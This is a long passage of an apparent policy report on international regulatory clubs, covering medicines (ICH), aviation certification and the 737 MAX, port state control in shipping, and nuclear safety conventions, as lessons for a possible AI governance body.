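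Abraham and Reed show that requirements fell and that the companies that benefited had helped write the new ones, but not how many harmful drugs reached patients as a result. ICH's defenders are largely people who took part in it. Regulators did not secure the final say over its guidelines until 2012, and for the 22 years before that, industry associations had more power than they do now. Patients' organisations still had no members' seats in 2021, although they could apply to be observers. A club that gave AI companies a similar seat would invite the same suspicion, and would need at least ICH's current rule that only governments adopt the final text.

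### Rules that poorer countries did not write

The stability guideline also shows that a rule written by a few rich regions may not suit other countries. Its storage conditions of 25°C and 60 percent humidity suit Brussels or Tokyo better than Jakarta. In 2003 ICH issued a supplement for hot countries with conditions of 30°C and 65 percent humidity. Regulators in Southeast Asia thought this was too dry for their climate and chose 75 percent. ICH withdrew its supplement in 2006 and left the matter to WHO and the regions concerned.

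The cost of compliance is harder to fix than a standard that specifies the wrong humidity. At a WHO meeting in 2001, participants worried that local manufacturers of cheap generic medicines could not meet standards designed for new drugs in rich markets. If those manufacturers closed, patients might lose an affordable medicine without getting a safer one. Some of ICH's supporters reply that a demanding standard gives weak regulators something to aim for, and that larger shared markets should bring prices down. Both effects are possible, and the balance probably depends on how much training support a country gets and how long it has to adapt.

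The reform partly addressed the complaint about representation. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa are now members and can vote on guidelines. But voting on guidelines matters less than helping to draft them, and the experts who do the drafting still come mainly from rich countries. Of the 759 people in ICH's working groups in May 2021, 58 percent came from Canada, Switzerland or the founding members. The founding regulators can each send two experts to a group, while most other parties can send one.

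### ICH against the four tests

ICH guidelines are generally very specific. For example, two competent laboratories would agree on whether a company had stored its samples at the required temperature. The newer guidelines on managing risk leave more to judgement, so compliance with them is harder to check.

Its members have also put most of the rules into practice. *ICH survey shows uptick in guideline implementation* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that implementation of the five Tier 2 guidelines among the newer participants rose from 47 percent in 2019 to 64 percent in 2021 and 73 percent in 2024. Tier 3 implementation rose from 70 percent in 2021 to 79 percent in 2024, partly because of China. Membership grew between the surveys, so the figures don't track the same set of regulators. Some guidelines still take a long time to implement. *Global Adoption Status and Implementation of ICH Guidelines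 Q12, Q2(R2), and Q14* (Lohani) describes slow worldwide implementation of a 2019 guideline on changes to a medicine after approval.

Both regulators and companies face checks. An independent research centre runs the implementation survey and compares what regulators declare with what companies experience, which makes it harder for a regulator to exaggerate. The results help decide which newer members can stand for the Management Committee. Losing that chance is a much milder penalty than companies face, since a national regulator can refuse to approve their medicine. ICH does not inspect factories itself, and the long delay in the EU–US agreement shows how much work the members had to do before they would trust one another's inspectors.

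ICH has unusual reach beyond its membership. Australia follows the older stability guideline as an observer, according to *ICH Topic Q 1 A (R2)*, a page from its medicines regulator, the TGA. India, one of the largest exporters of generic medicines, was also only an observer in 2021. Its manufacturers still have to satisfy the FDA to sell to Americans, and the FDA can stop their shipments at the border.

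## How did aviation regulators come to accept each other's certificates?

Medicines regulators share a file but decide separately. Aviation regulators rely on one another more, because an airliner may land in three countries in a day and they can't each examine it first. In December 1944, 52 states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago. It requires members to recognise the airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences that other members issue, provided the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as an agreed minimum.

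The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), later a United Nations agency, to set that minimum. *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes ICAO's standards as "presumptively binding" on members. A government can depart from a standard and remain a member, but it has to tell ICAO how its own rule differs.

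The right to declare differences made the convention easy to join, but the Soviet Union, one of the largest aircraft-building countries, took no part in the worldwide standards for a quarter of a century. It refused to attend the Chicago conference because it objected to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, and it did not join ICAO until 1970. ICAO now has 193 members.

A Chicago certificate covers one aircraft on one country's register. If an airline in another country buys the same model, that country's regulator has to approve the design before registering the aircraft. Regulators approve a design by issuing a type certificate, after tests that can take years. ICAO's minimum standards are too general for one regulator to accept another's type certificate without its own review. Smaller groups of regulators with similar rules and skills have therefore built enough trust among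 themselves to accept each other's certificates.

### Europe's shared codes

In 1970 several European regulators began writing common codes for large aeroplanes and engines. Companies from different countries were starting to build aircraft together, as Airbus did, and wanted one set of requirements. The group became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), and its codes later also covered maintenance, airline operations and pilots' licences.

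The JAA could write a code but not enact it. It relied on each national authority to apply the text, which had no "force of law at source", according to the reference article *European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)*. EASA, the EU agency that replaced the JAA, says members did their best to harmonise but interpreted the shared standards differently. A manufacturer could therefore get different answers from two authorities about the same sentence, which raised its compliance costs. EASA has an interest in this account, but its claim is modest, since it complains about cost and inconsistency, not crashes.

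The EU made some airworthiness and maintenance rules binding in 1991. In 2002 it created EASA, which took over from the JAA on 28 September 2003 (Bentley, 2021). EASA issues a single type certificate for the whole EU. National authorities still carry out much of the daily supervision under EU law. The JAA continued to serve countries outside the EU until it closed in June 2009.

The remedy worked because the countries already shared a legislature and a court. Other groups of states seldom have either, so they are more likely to resemble the JAA.

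### How an American airliner gets a European certificate

The United States and the EU have separate laws and no common court, so they rely on an agreement that took effect on 1 May 2011. The FAA and EASA set out the details in their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, last amended in June 2025. Under this form of mutual recognition, each regulator gives the other's findings the same validity as its own. When the FAA certifies a Boeing aircraft, it also checks most of the design against European rules on EASA's behalf.

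How much the second regulator does depends on the project.

| Route | Typical project | What the second regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design change, most repairs | Issues nothing, and audits a sample of approvals each year |
| Streamlined validation | Routine change that needs a new certificate | Issues its own certificate within 15 working days, without a technical review |
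| Technical validation | New airliner | Examines selected items, then issues its own certificate |

A new Boeing airliner would go through technical validation in six steps.

1. Boeing applies through the FAA. The FAA sends EASA a description of the design, the rules that apply, any exemptions and a list of unusual features.
2. EASA works out which of its own rules the aircraft must meet. Both regulators publish lists of the places where their rules differ enough to require a change to the design, the manuals or the tests.
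3. EASA's specialists meet Boeing and the FAA to learn how the company is proving compliance. EASA's pilots normally fly the aircraft to get to know it, but they may not use these flights to repeat the FAA's work.
4. EASA writes a work plan of the items it will examine itself. Its managers must approve each review of a test report, with a reason, and the FAA can challenge any item outside the agreed criteria.
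5. The FAA checks everything else against the European rules and certifies in writing that the aircraft meets them.
6. EASA issues its own type certificate.

The agreed criteria for EASA's own review include new technology, new uses of old technology, exemptions, and a published list of "safety emphasis items". EASA's (2025) list for large aeroplanes includes human factors, electronic flight controls, cockpit touch screens, lithium batteries and fuselage doors. Some entries record very specific disagreements. For example, the FAA allows cockpit displays to show the position of the wing flaps based on the lever the pilot has moved, but EASA wants a signal from the flaps themselves because they may not have followed the lever. The FAA keeps a similar list for European airliners, and both regulators want to shorten the lists by aligning their rules.

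If the FAA and EASA disagree about what a rule means, the regulator that wrote it decides. Other disputes go up through layers of managers to a joint board, and no outside arbitrator can impose an answer. The two agencies also work with the regulators of Canada and Brazil on shared problems. This group is much smaller than ICAO, but it covers the home countries of Boeing, Airbus, Bombardier and Embraer.

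### Pressure on countries with weak regulators

Most countries build no airliners and matter to this system mainly because airlines are based there. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether foreign regulators supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. It publishes the result as Category 1 for a pass or Category 2 for a failure. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists the deficiencies that lead to a failure, such as a lack of the necessary laws. A country that fails has fallen short of ICAO standards it accepted itself, so it is harder for that country to complain that the United States is imposing its own.

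The FAA starts applying pressure before it changes a country's rating. While it discusses its findings with that country's government, it holds the country's flights to the United States at their existing level and may inspect its aircraft more often, according to the reference article *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*. If the talks fail, the FAA can recommend that the Department of Transportation suspend the right of the country's airlines to fly to the United States. Airlines from a Category 2 country can normally keep their existing US routes but not add new ones.

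Khairuddin and Zainuddin estimated the economic damage from the FAA's downgrade of Malaysia in November 2019. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They then used a model of trade between industries to simulate how losses in aviation would spread. They found that the downgrade could have reduced Malaysia's GDP by 722.5 million ringgit, or roughly $175 million. The pandemic began soon after the downgrade, so actual traffic figures could hardly have confirmed the estimate.

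Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021, after the FAA found at least 28 deficiencies. A tourism business council and a university research centre later estimated that Mexican airlines had lost $460 million and 2.3 million passengers because of the downgrade, as Aviacionaldia (2022) reported. The council had a reason to publicise a large number. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico during the freeze, so the safety measure also gave them an advantage over Mexican airlines. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had changed its aviation law.

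The EU acts against airlines directly. In the early 2000s, Europeans died in crashes involving airlines from Egypt, Tunisia, Colombia, Peru and Indonesia. Investigators repeatedly found weak supervision by the operators and their governments, according to Pierobon (2016). The EU published its first list of banned airlines in March 2006. It can ban one airline, or every airline from a country whose regulator it doesn't trust. In December 2024, the European Commission (2024) counted 129 banned airlines, 100 of them because of poor supervision in 15 countries. By July 2026, the figures were 154 airlines and 16 countries, according to Wood (2026).

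The Commission has twice judged its own list a success, but the record is more mixed. *Checking the List* (Werfelman, 2010) quotes an early Commission review that called it "a success story from every angle", and the European Commission (2019) concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. Yet the list already banned all airlines from 15 countries in November 2009, so the number of distrusted regulators has hardly changed, although some have reformed and others have taken their places. Travel Tomorrow reported that Kyrgyzstan's airlines came off the list in June 2026, after reforms and two decades of restrictions. A ban can protect European passengers throughout such a period while doing little for passengers inside the banned country.

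ICAO has no market that it can close to a country, so it relies on audits. Since 1999 it has sent teams to examine each member's ability to supervise aviation. They work through standard questions, and each unsatisfactory answer lowers the country's score. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP* records activities under the audit programme in 187 member states by the start of 2025. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO has found that countries with higher scores tend to have lower accident rates. But richer countries also have newer aircraft and better airports, so this correlation can't show that the audits prevented accidents.

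### The 737 MAX

The hardest test of trust between regulators was the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft from the United States, whose certificates other countries had relied on most. The FAA certified it in March 2017, and EASA validated it later that month. AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017) reports that in September the two regulators revised their procedures so that each could accept more of the other's approvals without technical involvement.

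A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. On 11 March the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the model airworthy. China and Indonesia grounded it the same day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. Canada and the United States were among the last, on 13 March.

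None of these regulators broke an agreement by acting before the FAA did. Every state controls its own airspace, and the FAA and EASA had never given up responsibility for safety at home.

A team from nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU and China, then reviewed the original certification with the FAA and NASA. It reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, so the agency knew too little to assess it properly. Validation is also vulnerable to this problem, because the second regulator concentrates on what the first has identified as new or unusual. If a manufacturer understates a feature to its home regulator, both regulators can miss it.

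EASA said it would not delegate approval of Boeing's repairs to the FAA. It reviewed the flight controls more broadly and sent its own pilots to test the modified aircraft. Canada and China also decided separately, which explains the gaps between the dates.

| Authority | Grounded the 737 MAX | Cleared its return |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
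| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |

The separate reviews led to some different conditions. Canada and the EU allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, but the FAA did not. EASA also restricted autopilot use in some precision landings, and Boeing agreed to develop a further safeguard against faulty sensor readings. These differences suggest that the additional reviews had some value, though airlines had to wait longer and follow different procedures. China's delay is harder to read as a purely technical judgement, because it came during a trade dispute with the United States.

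Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers in December 2020. In September 2021, without giving a reason, EASA added stability augmentation to the list of items it may check on American airliners. The MCAS case had brought this category of system under scrutiny. The FAA added human factors to its own list for European airliners in April 2022. EASA has since proposed a method for testing manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots will behave, as reported in FlightGlobal's *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification*. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS failure within seconds.

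The regulators still relied on each other after the crashes. In February 2023 they agreed on a plan to reduce the second regulator's involvement again, and they now record the hours it spends on each complex project. EASA must still process a design change under the FAA's classification, even if it disagrees, and can raise its doubts only through a later audit. The crashes made EASA more suspicious of particular systems, but it still depends on the FAA for most of the work because it could not repeat the whole certification of every American aircraft.

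### China's C919

China has belonged to ICAO's system for decades and has had an aviation safety agreement with the EU since September 2020. That agreement gives Chinese manufacturers a procedure for seeking European approval, but it doesn't create the confidence that the FAA and EASA built in each other over many years. The test case is the C919, a single-aisle airliner that state-owned Comac makes to compete with the 737 and the Airbus A320. China's regulator certified it in September 2022, and it has carried passengers within China since May 2023.

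EASA confirmed in January 2026 that its pilots had flown the C919 in Shanghai. European regulators were watching when the first C919s underwent deep maintenance checks in June, according to *China's first C919s get critical 'C-checks' as European regulators watch* (Chen, 2026). These checks should provide evidence of how durable the aircraft is. Unnamed sources cited in *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) said that by July the pilots were finishing their tests and had found no major hardware risks, but that the certification date was still unclear.

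Euronews' *Can China's C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026) reported that the C919 made its first international flight in August, so it can leave China without a European certificate. But foreign airlines outside Europe also care about that certificate. A Malaysia Aviation Group executive said Western approval would widen the aircraft's opportunities, according to *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026).

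China also has leverage. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that Airbus deliveries in China have been late because EASA has been slow to approve the C919. If so, China has retaliated against a technical process by restricting a rival's access to its market, which Nordhaus's model does not account for. EASA would then struggle to show that any approval of the C919 rested on safety alone.

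### Aviation against the four tests

Aviation's rules are generally specific. For example, engineers can measure whether a wing carries a required load or a brake stays below a given temperature. Rules about people are less exact. The FAA and EASA both require cockpits that help crews manage their own mistakes, but according to a paper on EASA's website, in recent validations the two had different expectations about how to show that a cockpit does this. A test of how an AI model behaves would probably raise the same difficulty.

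Members apply the rules unevenly. EU law and American regulations bind manufacturers, but many other countries struggle to apply even ICAO's minimum standards. Countries averaged 68.67 percent in audits from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. They scored only 57.14 percent on resolving the safety problems they had identified and 56.05 percent on investigating accidents.

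The FAA, EASA and ICAO all inspect or audit other authorities, yet regulators on both sides of the Atlantic missed the danger in MCAS. The certification system recovered partly because several regulators had kept the skill and legal power to act alone. If a club's members had handed all their testing to one country, they would have had to wait for that country to reverse its decision.

Aviation regulation influences outside countries more than medicines regulation does, because an airline that wants to fly abroad needs permission to land. It has less influence on a government prepared to lose access. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia re-registered hundreds of foreign-owned airliners without their owners' consent so that its airlines could keep flying them. The EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list of banned airlines that April, but they continued to fly at home and to countries that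 would still accept them.

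## How do shipping states enforce safety rules on outsiders?

A shipowner can choose which country regulates a ship by choosing where to register it. A merchant ship flies the flag of the country that registers it and follows that country's law on the high seas. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register ships for owners from anywhere and earn fees for doing so. An owner who dislikes strict supervision can therefore move to a laxer flag, and a registry that becomes stricter may lose business. If a tanker breaks up, its oil can wash onto the beaches of a country that had no part in supervising it.

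Most shipping safety rules are worldwide. Governments agreed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) in 1914, after the Titanic sank. The current version covers a ship's structure, fire protection, lifeboats and radio. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, maintains SOLAS and the main treaty on pollution from ships (MARPOL). An amendment to SOLAS normally takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage do, so a few reluctant states can't hold up a technical change.

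Flag states, not the IMO, are responsible for inspecting ships, and they usually delegate the technical work to classification societies. These private organisations, such as Lloyd's Register and Norway's DNV, write engineering rules for hulls and machinery and survey ships against them. The shipowner chooses and pays the society, which gives a weak society a reason to be lenient. The societies' records differ widely. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the annual report of a European inspection agreement, covers 18,350 inspections of ships with DNV certificates between 2023 and 2025. In 26 of them, inspectors held the ship in port over faults linked to DNV's work. The same happened in six of 106 inspections for the small Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping.

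### From the Amoco Cadiz to the Paris Memorandum

On 2 March 1978, several western European maritime authorities signed an agreement in The Hague to check living and working conditions on visiting ships. Two weeks later the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany. It spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil, according to Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission*, which lists poor monitoring of the ship's condition and inadequate crew training among the causes. In January 1982, fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which covered safety and pollution as well. According to the Paris MoU's own account, a strong public outcry over the spill had pushed governments towards this broader agreement.

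Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports. A country could do this alone, but a strict port might lose cargo to a lenient neighbour. The preamble to the Paris Memorandum, which coordinates these inspections, mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports. Once ports from Norway to Greece followed the same procedure, a shipowner could avoid it only by giving up much of Europe's trade.

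The members agreed to inspect ships against existing treaties, initially seven (Paris MoU, 2022), instead of writing new safety rules. This spared them the long drafting that medicines regulators went through, and it weakened the complaint that a few rich states were imposing their own standards. A flag state can't exempt its ships by refusing to sign a treaty. Members treat those ships no better than others, and inspect them more closely because they lack the treaty's certificates.

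The agreement now has 27 active members, covering most of coastal Europe plus Canada. Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019), a consolidated text, requires an applicant to have the consent of every member, trained inspectors, and a flag whose detention rate has not exceeded the average in any of the previous three years. But a flag state doesn't have to join for its ships to use members' ports. Members deny access to substandard ships from any country, and a well-kept Liberian tanker can enter Rotterdam as freely as a Dutch one.

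### How an inspection works

Inspectors can't board every ship on every visit, so a shared database recalculates each ship's risk daily. The consolidated text assigns points to each ship, and a ship with five or more is high risk.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag on the Black List | 1 or 2, depending on its record |
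| Poorly rated classification society | 1 |
| Poorly rated operating company | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

A 15-year-old oil tanker flying Cameroon's flag would score 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, making it high risk. Under Liberia's flag, the same ship would score 3 and count as standard risk. Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* says a high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after its last one, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months, and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36. Moving to a better flag could therefore halve the number of inspections. Once a ship's time window closes, members must inspect it at its next port call. A collision or a suspected illegal discharge also triggers an inspection. Each member has an annual quota, which the Council of the EU calls its "fair share", so no country can leave all the work to its neighbours.

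The inspector boards the ship, checks its certificates and general condition, and looks further if there are clear grounds for doubt. High-risk ships get a more thorough examination from the start. The inspector records each deficiency, such as a fire door that doesn't close. If a fault is clearly hazardous, the authority detains the ship until the owner fixes the fault, or allows the ship to sail only to a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection, and an appeal does not release the ship. Detention also penalizes the owner because the ship earns nothing while it is held.

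Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found deficiencies in 60 percent of inspections and detained ships in 688, or 4.18 percent. The detention rate was up from 4.03 percent in 2024 and remains well above its pre-pandemic level. The Paris MoU has found no single cause for the higher rate.

Members also rank flags publicly on a White, Grey or Black List, using three years of inspections. The ranking allows for luck, because a flag with few ships could have a bad year by chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limit for the Black List is:

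0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

The formula treats a detention rate of 7 percent as normal. Its last term adds a margin so that a flag with that underlying rate would exceed the limit by chance only about one time in 20. Ships flying Cameroon's flag had 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives a limit of 15 detentions, but they had 44. A similar formula with the margin subtracted sets the limit for the White List. Norway had 1,742 inspections and could have had up to 104 detentions within that limit. It had 23. The latest lists contain 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The 7 percent benchmark is generous because the actual average is close to 4 percent, and Panama is on the White List with a rate of 5.9 percent. Members plan to introduce a new method in July 2027.

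Members ban ships from their ports after repeated detentions. A ship with a Black List flag is banned after its third detention in 36 months, and one with a Grey List flag after its third in 24 months. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second 12 and the third 24. If the ship is detained again after that, the ban is permanent. Members imposed 19 bans in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. Some of the 2025 bans were on ships that failed to go to a repair yard as ordered.

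### Do inspections prevent accidents?

The best-known result comes from *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008), which used Poisson models to analyse deficiency counts in 4,080 Swedish inspection records from 1996 to 2001. A ship's age, type and flag all helped to predict its deficiencies. When inspectors examined a ship again, as they did in 874 cases, they reported 63 percent fewer deficiencies than before.

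This suggests that owners repair what inspectors find, but it probably overstates the effect. Some ships with unusually many faults at one inspection would have had fewer at the next anyway. The comparison also lacks a group of similar, uninspected ships. In addition, a fault that the owner corrects may never have threatened the ship.

The evidence that inspections reduce accidents is weaker. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (2007) combined 183,819 inspections from several regions with six years of accident records. It found a measurable effect on the probability of very serious accidents, but none on serious or less serious ones. This offers some support for inspections, since very serious accidents matter most. But *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) found that inspecting some ships more often did not necessarily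 lower their accident risk, and that the risk could even be higher. One likely explanation is that inspectors choose ships that are already dangerous, which makes the effect of inspections hard to measure.

Several researchers think that inspectors often choose the wrong ships. *Ship inspection strategies* (Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp, 2011) examined more than 400,000 ship arrivals and concluded that authorities could improve safety considerably by selecting ships according to their accident risk. A later study, reported by TradeWinds, found that more than 70 percent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. The study estimates that better prediction could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss. A system that relies on past detentions can miss a ship that has passed its inspections but has features in common with ships that sink.

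### How two large markets changed the design of tankers

Port inspections enforce existing rules, but control of ports can also create new ones, as happened with double hulls. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers in American waters to have a second hull inside the first, so that a moderate impact would not open the cargo tanks. It also set deadlines for phasing out older single-hulled tankers, most of them by 2010. The law applied to foreign ships as well as American ones.

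The United States was the world's largest oil importer, so few owners wanted a new tanker that could never enter its ports. Even governments that disliked the American decision had a reason to prefer one global rule to a market divided between two kinds of tanker. In 1992 the IMO adopted a worldwide rule for new tankers, but it also accepted alternative designs that gave equivalent protection, and the United States kept its own stricter law.

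Europe used the same method after the Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker with a single hull, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999. European officials feared that owners would send old tankers to Europe as American ports closed to them. The European Commission proposed a regional ban with a timetable close to the American one, and in 2001 the IMO agreed to retire single-hulled tankers sooner. After the Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the EU barred single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports. The IMO tightened its worldwide timetable again within months.

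In each case, lawmakers in the large market passed their own law without waiting for consensus, which changed what other states could expect if talks failed. The threat was credible because voters at home had seen the oil spills and because single-hulled tankers are easy to recognise in port. Even so, replacing the old fleet took about two decades.

### Easier ports, and ships that never enter one

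A ban from Paris MoU ports does not stop an owner from using the ship elsewhere. Other regions have copied the Paris agreement but apply it unevenly. The Abuja MoU's *Report of Annual Port State Inspection Data (APSID 2024)* covers West and Central Africa, IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* covers the Black Sea, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) covers the United States, which runs its own system.

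| Inspecting authorities | Year | Inspections | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris MoU | 2025 | 16,474 | 4.18% |
| Black Sea | 2025 | 5,117 | 6.78% |
| United States | 2025 | 8,999 | 0.85% |
| West and Central Africa | 2024 | 3,204 | 0.62% |

A low detention rate can mean that good ships visit or that inspectors overlook faults. It is fairer to compare inspections of ships from a single flag. Inspectors in West and Central Africa found deficiencies in 17 of 160 inspections of Singaporean ships in 2024, or 11 percent. Paris MoU inspectors found them in 303 of 572 inspections in 2025, or 53 percent. The two regions may receive different Singaporean ships, but the size of the gap suggests that the inspections also differ. Asia's inspections look more like Europe's. *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025* reports that Tokyo MOU countries found deficiencies in about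 65 percent of their 35,546 inspections that year.

The Paris MoU has also shrunk for political reasons. Russia joined in 1996, and the other members suspended it in May 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian inspectors had helped enforce the common rules. PortNews' *Three vessels refused access to the Paris MoU region* (2018) describes two ships with Comoros flags that lost access to the whole region after Russian ports detained them, each for the third time. The club also has little influence left over Russia's own ships. Its members inspected only four in 2025.

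The shadow fleet is a larger problem. Since Western governments restricted shipping and insurance for Russian oil in 2022, traders have relied on hundreds of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance. Some fly the flag of a country that never registered them. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them outside its inspection system. The law of the sea generally lets foreign ships pass along a coast, and coastal states have much less power over a passing ship than over one in port. Sanctions also weaken the threat of a ban, because an owner who already can't trade with Europe loses nothing by being banned. An AI club that enforced its standards by restricting market access would have the same difficulty with a developer that sold nothing to its members.

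### The postponed vote on shipping emissions

States with large markets can also use their power to block a rule. In April 2025 the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a worldwide fuel standard with a charge on ships that emitted too much. Governments were due to adopt it that October. Before the meeting, the United States threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and other penalties. Saudi Arabia then proposed a year's delay, which passed by 57 votes to 49.

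The IMO's Net-Zero Framework still had broad support when talks resumed in 2026. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) lists the EU, China, Brazil and small island states among its backers, and oil producers as its main opponents. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that it came through the September negotiations largely intact. But the IMO did not vote on it at its London meeting from 30 November to 4 December, and used the day reserved for the vote for further talks, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

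Governments agreed instead on the outline of a weaker text. The earlier framework had two levels of emissions targets, and ships that missed them would have paid into a fund to help developing countries. The outline starts with a single level and leaves its strictness undecided. It would also let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects, and possibly profit from them, instead of paying into the fund. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and negotiations continue in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO Secretary-General defended the delay, arguing that forcing a decision that damaged unity could make the rules harder to put into practice later.

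The EU has charged ships for emissions under its own law since 2024, so a global rule could still follow, as it did with double hulls. Shipowners want to avoid paying twice, and in Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026), the head of the International Chamber of Shipping calls for a single IMO measure to replace such regional charges. This time, however, the two markets that forced the change in tanker design are on opposite sides.

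### Shipping against the four tests

Most of the rules are specific enough to check, and many concern physical equipment. Fire safety accounts for 17 percent of the deficiencies that Paris MoU inspectors record. Inspectors must use more judgement to decide whether a fault is dangerous enough to justify detention. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) found that EU states differed significantly in how often they reported deficiencies and detained ships.

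Members put the agreement into practice. The Paris Memorandum began as an understanding between authorities, but EU law now requires EU member states to carry out its inspections. Members have also kept it up to date, amending it 46 times by May 2025, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. Once a two-thirds majority adopts an amendment, members that stay silent are counted as consenting, but a single objection can still block it.

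Inspection is the strongest part of the system. Inspectors must not have a commercial interest in the ships or the port, or work for a classification society. They board the ship instead of relying on the owner's account, and they can stop it from leaving. They also publish the results, so charterers and insurers can avoid a ship with a bad record.

The agreement affects states that could never join it. Ships from Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands accounted for 35 percent of Paris MoU inspections in 2025. Liberia, whose flag the Amoco Cadiz flew, is now on the White List, with 276 detentions in 6,319 inspections over three years. American inspections and pressure from insurers probably contributed to that record too, but a registry that competes for owners now has a commercial reason to keep its ships from being detained in European ports.

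## Why are nuclear safety rules shared only in part?

A country can turn away an unsafe ship from its ports but has no such power over an unsafe reactor across its border. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe, including to countries with no reactors. Governments have since agreed on principles for reactor safety, but each country still sets most of the detailed rules and makes all final decisions itself.

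International nuclear rules address three separate dangers that people often run together.

| Field | Danger | Who does the work | What a state that falls short can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | An accident releases radiation | National regulators, under a global convention | Questions from other governments |
| Safeguards | A government diverts civilian material to weapons | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency | A report to the UN Security Council |
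| Export controls | A buyer uses imported technology to make weapons | Supplier countries, under shared guidelines | Suppliers refuse to sell |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has very different powers over nuclear safety and safeguards. Most states have promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, and under safeguards they must let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material. On safety, the IAEA publishes standards, but it sends experts to a reactor only if the government invites them. Anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" therefore needs to say which role the new body would copy.

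### A convention without penalties

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in June 1994, deliberately contains no binding technical standards. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a design meant to win wide support, especially from countries whose Soviet-built reactors lacked basic safety features. Strict rules might have kept out the countries that other governments were worried about. *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) notes that all of these countries eventually ratified the convention.

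The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each party to license its nuclear plants, assess their safety throughout their lives and prepare for emergencies. Each party must also keep its regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. But the convention doesn't define how safe a reactor has to be. A government that can't bring an old plant up to standard should plan to close it "as soon as practically possible", and may consider the country's energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date.

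The parties monitor one another's safety records through peer review, which the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* describes as "non-coercive". Each government submits a report on its reactors about seven and a half months before a review meeting. Other governments send written questions, which the reporting government answers about a month before the meeting. A group of countries then discusses the report and agrees on findings. The debates are confidential, and nobody inspects a reactor as part of the review. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must consult each other, but the text provides no further remedy.

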